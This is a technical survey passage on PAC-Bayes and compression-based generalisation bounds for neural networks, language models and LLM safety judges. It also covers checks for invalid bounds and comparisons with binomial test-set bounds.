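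The errors are those of the randomised predictor. The CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights. It does better when 70% of the data is used for the prior, mainly because the prior's centre is then a better classifier, with a test error of 14.9% instead of 16.9%.

In these runs Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replaced Pinsker's inequality in the training objective with the refined version behind the formula of Thiemann and co-authors. With B again the right-hand side of the kl bound, solving it directly for R(ρ) gives

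R(ρ) ≤ (√(r(ρ) + B/2) + √(B/2))².

They also tried the formula of Thiemann and co-authors itself, which has a parameter t. At the best t the two formulas are equal, and both give 0.0764 in the running example. The differences the paper reports must therefore come from how gradient descent handled the extra parameter.

Multiplying the KL term by a small factor during training is a common trick. In the same paper's results on MNIST with a random prior, this trick lowered the test error from 5.1% to 3.1% but raised the bound from 0.217 to 0.282, because the certificate must include the full KL term.

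The printed CIFAR-10 bounds seem slightly too small. For one run of the 15-layer network, with a prior trained on 70% of the data, the paper gives an empirical error of 0.1548, a divergence of 0.0003 per example and a bound of 0.1667. That left 15,000 examples for the bound. With δ = 0.025, the kl formula gives 0.171 for n = 15,000 and matches the printed value only if n includes all 50,000 training images.

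In these experiments the posterior hardly improves on the prior's centre. On MNIST both misclassify 1.04% of the test images, and on CIFAR-10 the error falls only from 14.9% to 14.6%. Most of the learning happens while training the prior, so the certificate resembles an ordinary test-set bound on the remaining data.

In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid setting aside data for the prior. They trained the prior's centre on the whole sample with a noisy form of gradient descent, then corrected the bound for this reuse with a term based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. On MNIST, this gave a bound of 21% for a predictor with a 12% test error, and 65% for one with a 6% test error. The privacy guarantee held only in the limit of infinitely long training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same architecture with a split sample and obtained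 a bound of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0%.

Dziugaite and four co-authors showed in 2021 that training the prior on part of the sample can give a tighter bound than even the best prior that ignores the sample, which is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. When different samples lead to very different posteriors, their average is far from each of them, but a prior trained on part of the actual sample is already near the right one. The advantage also appears in practice. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight bounds with trained priors on six datasets. It also reports that the prior needs regularisation, meaning some restraint on how closely it fits its share of the data.

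### A code length in place of the KL divergence

A single network has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. Quantisation, which rounds every weight to a value from a short list, avoids this problem because it leaves only finitely many possible networks.

Suppose a program compresses each rounded network to a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then states that the numbers 2^(−ℓ), one for each string of length ℓ, sum to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. For a posterior that puts all its weight on one network h, whose string has length ℓ(h),

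KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ℓ(h)·ln 2.

Each bit adds 0.69. The posterior is a single fixed network, so computing r(ρ) takes no integral and no Monte Carlo correction.

The usual prior for this purpose goes back to Ray Solomonoff. It gives a network the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the network. K cannot be computed, but any compressed file gives an upper bound on it, provided a decoder fixed in advance can rebuild the network from the file. The file has to contain everything that depends on the sample, including the rounded weights and the list of values they can take. If the user picked the best of a thousand settings, the file needs 10 more bits to identify the choice.

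For a point posterior, a union bound can replace PAC-Bayes theory. Giving each network h the share π(h) of δ yields kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (ℓ(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is slightly tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound because it has no ln(2√n) term.

A network has to be compressed severely to give a useful bound. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. If a compressed network misclassifies 35% of these images, the bound is better than random guessing only if the compressed file is smaller than about 900 kilobytes. To bring the bound down to 0.5, the file has to be smaller than about 10 kilobytes. An uncompressed network with four million weights at 32 bits each takes 16 megabytes.

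In 2019, Wenda Zhou and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet by removing most of a trained network's weights, encoding the rest with fewer bits, and putting the compressed size into Catoni's bound. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and co-authors made the compressed network smaller by restricting the training itself. They set the weights to their initial values plus a fixed random matrix times a short vector, and trained only the vector. The compressed file then holds only the quantised vector, because the decoder can regenerate the matrix.

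Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) combine this method with a trained prior in *Bound to Disagree*. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on half of their CIFAR-10 training data and learned a compressed update of about 0.03 kilobytes from the rest. The network has a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%. As with Gaussian posteriors, almost all the accuracy comes from the first half of the data, and according to the paper the update improves the network marginally, if at all. (The paper's printed formula multiplies the code length by its own square. The correct complexity term is ℓ·ln 2 + 2·ln ℓ.) Their Gaussian version, which uses 60% or 70% of the data for the prior, has a divergence of only 1.6, a test error of 11.3% and a bound of 14.0%.

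These bounds cover the compressed or randomised network, whereas most users want a guarantee for the original. Bazinet and colleagues obtain one from the observation that if the original f is wrong on an example, then either the certified stand-in h is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

Estimating the probability of disagreement requires only fresh inputs, not labels. For an ordinary ResNet18 with a test error of 5.8%, the bound is 35.1% with the compressed stand-in and 28.1% with the Gaussian one. Much of this looseness is unavoidable. The two models disagree whenever the stand-in is wrong and the original is right, so the right-hand side is at least 2R(h) − R(f). This minimum is 16.8% when the stand-in's error is 11.3% and the original's is 5.8%.

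### Next-token bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. One obstacle to applying a compression bound is that the cross-entropy loss is unbounded. Lotfi and co-authors, in their first language-model paper (2024), bounded it by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a share of 0.001, the loss cannot exceed ln(50,000,000), or 17.7. The guarantee then covers the mixed model's loss.

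The file also has to be small, even though the model is huge. To achieve this, SubLoRA combines the random subspace with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin trained matrices.

Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the standard theorem allows only whole documents as examples. If documents average 1,000 tokens, n is 1,000 times smaller than the number of tokens. A second paper by Lotfi and co-authors, also from 2024, counts every token by using a concentration inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. This allows much longer files, and the paper used less restrictive compression, including quantisation of already trained models. The guarantee is narrower, because it covers the model's average loss on a newly drawn next token after each context in the training text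 and does not directly cover new documents.

The same approach works for prompt optimisation, which keeps a model's weights fixed and searches for the instruction that makes it do best on a task. Each prompt counts as a predictor. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a uniform prior can make the bound vacuous when labelled data are scarce, because there are so many possible prompts. For example, a uniform prior over prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives a divergence of 576. With 500 examples, an empirical error of 10% and δ = 0.05, the kl bound is 0.80. If a language model serves as the prior and gives the chosen prompt a probability of exp(−100), the bound falls to 0.39.

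### Rewards averaged over all possible answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, each answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and usually 0 otherwise, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives compression bounds for models trained this way. Because a higher reward is better, each bound is a lower limit on the average reward for new questions.

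Here even the expected reward on the training questions cannot be computed exactly. The model draws its answer at random, so its expected reward on a question is an average over every possible answer of up to 4,096 tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and there are too many answers to sum over. Zhu and colleagues instead average over 64 sampled answers per question, and over 4,096 randomly chosen training questions rather than all of them.

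To prove a bound that holds for all compressed models at once, they have to separate the randomness from the model. They use the Gumbel-max trick. At each step one adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score, after dividing the score by the sampling temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the model and noise that has nothing to do with the model. With m training questions, n answers per question, m₀ sampled questions and a code of C bits, the average reward is at least the measured average minus

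√(ln(3/δ)/(2m₀)) + (1 + 1/√n)·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(3/δ))/(2m)).

They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. They trained a teacher with LoRA, then distilled it by training a smaller update, the student, to imitate it token by token. The student uses TinyLoRA, which trains only a small set of numbers that multiply fixed random matrices. It has 3,984 such numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and its file takes up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The guarantee covers the student, whose accuracy was 84% to 97% of the teacher's.

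For mathematics, with 456,285 questions and 7,726 bits, the formula subtracts 0.109 at δ = 0.05. The code length accounts for 0.077 of this, sampling the answers for 0.010, and using only 4,096 questions for 0.022. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the bounds are 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained base model's. For database queries, the student's measured accuracy is 0.64 and the base model's is 0.04. The printed bound is 0.56, but the formula gives 0.58 with the printed sample size and code length.

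The same amount of computation could give a tighter bound. For a fixed model, the expected reward on a question is an unknown number between 0 and 1, so the standard compression bound covers the step from the training questions to new ones without the Gumbel noise. Only one average for the finished model is then left to estimate. Zhu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 4,096 questions, 262,144 in total. If they had instead drawn a random question for each answer, the correction for sampling would have been 0.003, and the total for mathematics would have been 0.079 rather than 0.109.

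A training run used at most 12,800 questions, so the great majority were not used in training. A plain test-set bound on the unused questions would have a margin of about 0.002. All these guarantees also require the base model to be independent of the questions, which would fail if its developers had trained it on them. That is possible for the mathematics questions, which come from a public collection older than the model.

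### Safety judges and the newest bounds

The newest bounds, from November 2026, are also among the tightest for language models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* certifies models that decide whether another system's answer to a prompt is safe. The paper adapts five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to four labelled datasets. It uses the same data for training and for the bound, with no separate validation set.

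Their main improvement reduces the overhead of the file. With one trained number per layer, a 32-layer model needs only 64 bits for the numbers, at 2 bits each. But each layer also had its own 16-bit scale for converting the rounded values back to weights, which added 512 bits. Using a single scale for the whole model reduces the total from 576 to 80 bits. For a judge that errs on 15% of 792 examples, with δ = 0.05, this alone lowers the bound from about 0.65 to 0.34.

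The table gives the results for Qwen3Guard, a judge model with 8 billion weights. The ordinary LoRA update has many more trained parameters, and its bound is vacuous on every dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, compressed | Bound, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.360 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.265 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.112 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
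| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.169 |

On BeaverTails the bound is within one percentage point of the measured error. The certified judge is less accurate than the one without a useful certificate, by two points on BeaverTails and six on Egida. Most of this loss occurs before quantisation, because the certified judge has so few trained parameters.

More compression does not always tighten the bound. On the two small datasets, rounding to 2 bits gave the best average bound, because the code length divided by n is large there. On the two large datasets, rounding to 4 bits was better, because coarser rounding raised the empirical error by more than it reduced the code length divided by n.

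The paper also certifies the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. This score matters when a system blocks answers above some probability threshold. For the same judge on BeaverTails, the bound is 0.138 and the measured score is 0.131. Both guarantees hold only for answers from the same source as the labelled data. Changing the model that writes the answers, its system prompt or its sampling settings would require a new certificate.

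## Checking a reported bound

Readers should check that a PAC-Bayes bound is valid before asking whether it is tight. To illustrate, this section again uses the posterior that errs on 2% of 10,000 examples, with a KL divergence of 200 and δ = 0.05.

### A floor that catches some errors

A result that Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, proved gives a quick first test. They consider all bounds for independent data that follow the steps of the general theorem, with any convex function of the empirical and true risk in the change of measure. Hoeffding's form, Catoni's bound and the kl bound all belong to this family. None of them can be smaller than the largest p for which

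kl(r(ρ)‖p) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n.

This is the kl bound without its ln(2√n) term, and it gives 0.0620 in the running example. A smaller reported value is wrong unless the bound also uses the variance, replaces the KL divergence with something else, or covers a single predictor. For example, the misprinted version of Tolstikhin and Seldin's formula gives 0.0612.

A value exactly equal to the floor is also suspicious, because minimising Catoni's bound over λ after seeing the sample produces this number. Foong and colleagues call such tuning "illegal". The union bound proves that the floor is a valid bound for a single predictor from a countable set, but nobody has proved this for every randomised predictor.

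### Seven checks

*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) describes a protocol that goes back to Langford. A learner sends the prior to a verifier before the verifier draws the sample. Most of the checks below test whether the learner could have sent a given choice in advance.

1. The prior must not depend on any example that the bound counts. The sign of a fault is an n equal to the whole training set when part of that set trained the prior.
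2. The user must have fixed λ, the prior's variance and every other setting in advance, or paid for the choice with a union bound. Look for ln(1/δ) where a search over L values requires ln(L/δ). Foong and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the data between prior and bound without paying for the choice, and say so. With δ = 0.1, paying for five divisions would add ln 5 = 1.6 to a ln(1/δ) of only 2.3.
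3. The same rule applies to a clipping level. A cap that equals the largest loss in the sample, or lies just above it, probably came from the sample.
4. The user must not have stopped collecting data because the bound had become small enough. An odd sample size with no explanation is a hint. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives versions that hold at every sample size simultaneously, for a small extra term.
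5. The failure probabilities must add up to the stated δ. The usual fault is a δ that appears in full both in the PAC-Bayes formula and in the Monte Carlo correction. Dziugaite and Roy do this correctly: their confidence of 0.965 is 1 − 0.025 − 0.01.
6. No term may be a property of the population unless the user has a proven limit on it. The sign is a variance, second moment or spectral gap whose value comes from the sample with no margin added. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) rules out this substitution for its own second-moment term.
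7. Every average over random draws needs a margin. Phrases such as "averaged over 100 networks" with no second failure probability reveal the fault.

The sixth fault can be serious even in a simple case. Suppose a fixed predictor has a true risk of 0.02. It makes no errors on 100 examples with probability 0.13, and the sample variance is then zero. Using this in place of the true variance in Bernstein's bound with δ = 0.05 gives 0.010, which is below the true risk. The bound therefore fails on at least 13% of samples, when it should fail on at most 5%.

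A reader cannot tell from the formula whether the examples are dependent or whether the data come from a different source than the one where the predictor will be used. To find out, a reader has to check how the data were collected, for instance whether the same patient appears several times.

### Splitting the gap

The best way to find out why a valid bound is loose is to compute it on synthetic data, where one can measure the true risk on millions of fresh examples. Suppose the running example is synthetic, with two equally common classes and a posterior whose true risk is 0.0230. The user applies Hoeffding's form with seven candidates for λ and estimates the empirical risk from 10,000 draws. The user allots 0.04 of δ to the bound and 0.01 to the draws. The best candidate, λ = 4,096, gives a reported bound of 0.1262.

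The terms of Hoeffding's form are additive, so the gap of 0.1032 can be divided exactly among them. Synthetic data also let us measure the exact moment term Ψ. Here nearly all predictors drawn from the prior perform at chance level, so Ψ is 208.3, close to Hoeffding's limit of 209.7.

| Part of the gap | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk below true risk | r(ρ) − R(ρ) | −0.0030 |
| KL divergence | KL(ρ‖π)/λ | 0.0488 |
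| Confidence | ln(1/0.04)/λ | 0.0008 |
| Grid for λ | ln 7/λ | 0.0005 |
| Exact moment term | Ψ/λ | 0.0508 |
| Hoeffding's replacement | λ/(8n) − Ψ/λ | 0.0004 |
| Monte Carlo correction | 0.0249 − 0.0200 | 0.0049 |

Using Hoeffding's limit in place of the exact moment term Ψ barely loosens the bound here, but Ψ itself is the largest part of the gap. A better limit on Ψ would therefore not help, whereas a different theorem would. With the same posterior and the same draws, the kl bound gives 0.0706. Computing several bounds for one posterior is therefore also useful.

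The kl bound is not a sum, so measuring how much an ingredient contributes means removing it and recomputing the bound. Without Monte Carlo error, the bound is 0.0627. Setting the KL divergence to zero lowers it to 0.0262, while removing ln(2√n) lowers it only to the floor of 0.0620. The reductions do not add up exactly because the inverse of kl is nonlinear.

Using a Gaussian posterior may account for part of the divergence term, and the earlier comparison with the Gibbs posterior measures that part. Ujváry (2023), in *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, found that the difference between the Gaussian and Gibbs bounds shrank as the networks became deeper, and that more data tightened the Gibbs bounds more than the Gaussian ones. Such estimates can be used to diagnose looseness but not as certificates.

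### Does the gap shrink with more data?

The next test is to repeat the experiment with larger samples. If the divergence stays at 200 and the empirical risk at 0.02, going from 10,000 to 40,000 examples lowers the kl bound from 0.0627 to 0.0378. If the divergence instead grows in proportion to the sample, to 800, the bound falls only to 0.0619. A plot of KL(ρ‖π)/n against n therefore gives most of the information needed. The autoencoder bound is an exception because its moment replacement keeps it near twice the true risk, however small the divergence.

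A bound that doesn't shrink as the sample grows may be accurate. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that balances the training error, measured through its entropy, against the KL divergence. With equal weights, the rule is closely related to ordinary Bayesian prediction, and its error can tend to 27.8% as the sample grows, even when a simple posterior with an error of 10% exists. The kl bound tends to the same value for a posterior with no training errors and a divergence of 0.469 bits per example, so here the high bound reflects real overfitting. The remedy is to increase the weight on the divergence as the sample grows, ideally in proportion to the square root of the sample size.

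In other cases the bound is vacuous because of a limitation in the theory. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) constructs convex problems in which a PAC-Bayes bound for gradient descent stays vacuous with constant probability at every sample size. Adding noise to the final weights makes the divergence finite, but then either the divergence or the change in loss remains large. The result uses the prior with the smallest average divergence, and the paper leaves open whether another prior would give a tighter bound. Comparing the bound with the true risk on synthetic data distinguishes this situation from real overfitting.

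### The test-set bound

The main rival to a PAC-Bayes bound is much simpler. The user sets aside m examples, trains on the rest, and counts the errors on the m test examples. If the predictor's true risk is p, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at most k errors is

F(k, p) = the sum over i from 0 to k of (m choose i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ.

The probability F(k, p) of at most k test errors falls as the true risk p rises. The test-set bound is the largest p for which F(k, p) is at least δ, where k is the observed number of errors. Bisection finds this p, just as it inverts the kl divergence.

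To prove the theorem, suppose the true risk R is above the bound. Then the observed count k satisfies F(k, R) < δ. Since F rises with k, the counts that satisfy this inequality run from 0 up to some k*. The probability of observing one of them is F(k*, R), which is below δ, so the bound fails with probability less than δ. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) attributes the theorem to Langford (2005).

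Suppose a predictor makes 20 errors on 1,000 test examples, and δ = 0.05. If its true error rate p were 0.025, the probability of 20 errors or fewer would be well above 0.05, and at p = 0.035 it would be far below. Bisection finds that the probability equals 0.05 at p ≈ 0.0289, which is the upper bound on the true error rate. The table compares this value with looser bounds on the same data.

| Bound for 20 errors in 1,000 | Value |
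|---|---|
| Binomial tail inversion | 0.0289 |
| Inverse of kl with ln(1/δ), called the Chernoff bound | 0.0328 |
| PAC-Bayes kl bound with posterior equal to prior | 0.0415 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0587 |

When there are no test errors, the binomial formula has a closed form, which *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) states as 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/m). For 1,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0030. The bound also covers a randomised predictor if the user draws a new predictor from ρ for each test example, because the errors are then independent and each has probability R(ρ).

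In the running example the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.0627. A user could instead train on 9,000 examples and test on the other 1,000. If the resulting predictor made 49 test errors, an error rate of 4.9%, its test-set bound would be 0.0618, and fewer errors would make it smaller still. Unless the last 1,000 examples matter a great deal for training, holding them out for testing gives a smaller bound than PAC-Bayes.

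The same pattern holds for neural networks. In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) looked at 14 published PAC-Bayes certificates whose priors were trained on part of the data. For each, they estimated the test-set bound for the prior's centre if the rest of the data had served as a test set. The test-set bound was smaller than the certificate in 13 cases, for example 0.0120 against 0.0155 for a convolutional network on MNIST. The exception was a dataset on electricity prices, where the test-set bound was 0.229 and the certificate 0.223. These test-set bounds are projections, because they combine the error on separate test data with the size of the held-out part. The CIFAR-10 calculations also use 18,000 held-out images when only 15,000 remained, but correcting this changes the bound by less than 0.001.

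### Thirty examples

With very little data, the predictor needs every example, so holding some out as a test set makes it worse. Foong and colleagues asked how tight each kind of bound could be with 30 or 60 examples if everything about it were optimised. They generated 80,000 small classification problems with one input and two classes, and used them to train a neural network that reads a dataset and outputs a Gaussian posterior. They trained a separate version for each bound, so that each had a learning algorithm suited to it. For some versions they also learned the prior and the function in the change of measure. They then measured the average bound on 1,024 new problems, with δ = 0.1.

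The PAC-Bayes kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound and the bound with a learned function were nearly as tight as any choice of function could make them. When 40% of the data was used for the prior, both were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The tightest was the binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing.

The details matter with only 30 examples. This split leaves 18 for testing. If the predictor errs on one of them, the binomial bound is 0.200, the Chernoff bound 0.244 and the PAC-Bayes kl bound with zero divergence 0.347. The term ln(2√n) accounts for the 0.103 difference between the last two, though it hardly matters for 10,000 examples.

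However, at the same 40% split, the predictor with the best guarantee had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictor, which had used all 30 examples.

The paper ends with two open problems. The first is whether some convex function always attains the floor, which would prove that ln(2√n) is unnecessary. The second is whether a PAC-Bayes bound can reduce to the binomial test-set bound when the posterior equals the prior. No bound in the family that Foong and colleagues studied can, because the floor equals the Chernoff bound in that case.

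In 2025, Guan and colleagues partly solved the first problem by bounding the probability of failure directly instead of averaging an exponential. For a finite set of predictors and a uniform prior, this removes the term ln(2√n). In their experiment with 50 predictors, 100 examples and δ = 0.025, the numerator falls from 10.6 to 7.6. But the result applies only to single predictors, for which the union bound already gives the same value. For a non-uniform prior, their bound contains the smallest prior weight of any predictor, which makes it worse than the union bound for predictors with more weight.

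The term remains for general posteriors because the sum in the kl bound's proof grows like √n. In October 2026, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* still stated the theorem with ln(2√n/δ). *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* proves strictly tighter bounds using a different divergence, which the floor does not cover.

### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

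Researchers also use PAC-Bayes bounds to explain why large networks do well on new data. Ujváry argues that any bound gives sufficient conditions for a low true risk, and that if the bound is tight, other factors are unlikely to matter much.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that the quality of a bound depends mostly on the prior. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the smallest achievable value depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over values of the empirical risk. The structure of the network and the way the data arise matter only through this distribution. A good bound is therefore possible only if the prior already gives enough weight to predictors that fit the sample well.

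Suppose the prior gives weight q to predictors without training errors, and the posterior is the prior restricted to them. The divergence is then ln(1/q), and the Hoeffding form of the bound at the best λ is √(ln(1/(qδ))/(2n)). To certify an error of 1.5% on MNIST, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, q has to be at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a similar condition for predictors with few errors.

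They compare this threshold with the weight that simple priors give to the correct answer. A prior that sorts the digits perfectly into ten groups and assigns the ten labels at random gives it a weight of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the threshold. With 20 groups, each labelled at random, the weight is 10⁻²⁰, which is too small. Guessing the label of every image at random gives a weight below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

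The threshold is much stricter than necessary because it comes from Hoeffding's form of the bound. With the kl bound, the same calculation requires only q ≥ 10⁻³⁹⁰, which the prior with 20 groups easily satisfies. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less. Their qualitative point still holds, because random guessing fails even the looser threshold by a huge margin. The kl bound allows about 1,300 bits to come from the sample, whereas specifying the 60,000 labels without any knowledge of digits takes about 199,000.

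Compression-based priors give defenders of PAC-Bayes their best evidence, because these priors need no training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the resulting bounds are tight, but attribute the tightness to the idea that good networks are compressible rather than to PAC-Bayes theory. That seems fair, because the bound turns compressibility into a guarantee but doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks.

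Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue more generally that neither class size nor past experience can settle the choice of prior. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but a cubic function, computed modulo 19, also fits the three points and maps 0 to 9. Each function belongs to a class of 361 functions, and a uniform prior over either class gives the same divergence, ln 361 ≈ 5.9. Past experience cannot settle the choice because learning which priors work is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

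Their solution is Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, modified so that programs may use all the information already available to the learner. They prove that another method can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that that method's code already contains information about the data.

Solomonoff's prior is usually criticised because program length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that a suitable language can make the prior favour any sequences of a given length, and they cite several philosophers who reject it as a standard for induction. Making the prior relative to the learner's information explains why it favours some sequences, but the prior still depends on the language. Solomonoff's predictor is also incomputable, so it gives no number for a particular network.

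Neither critique makes a certificate invalid. If the user fixed the prior in advance and the computed bound is low, the guarantee holds regardless of why the prior worked well.

### When PAC-Bayes is the better tool

PAC-Bayes is most useful when every example is needed for training. In the experiments with 30 examples, accepting a somewhat weaker guarantee gives a predictor with about half the error.

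A PAC-Bayes bound also helps when the learner chooses from a continuous range of posteriors, because it holds for all of them at once. The advantage is smaller for a finite choice, because a union bound can extend a test-set bound to every candidate. If the predictor with 20 test errors is the best of 1,000 candidates tried on the same 1,000 test examples, the union bound raises its test-set bound only from 0.0289 to about 0.043.

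The posterior can also improve greatly on the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues describe a case with 500 examples and two predictors, one perfect on the sample and the other wrong half the time. A uniform prior has an average error of 25%, and a test-set bound on it could not be lower, but the Gibbs posterior has a bound of 6.2%.

The two methods can also work together. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* splits the posterior's loss into the loss of reference predictors, trained on part of the data, and the posterior's excess loss over them. The binomial tail bounds the reference predictors' loss, and a PAC-Bayes bound covers the excess, which is −1, 0 or 1 on each example and often zero. All the data can still influence the posterior, and the reference predictors' loss, which a test set measures well, gets the tighter bound.
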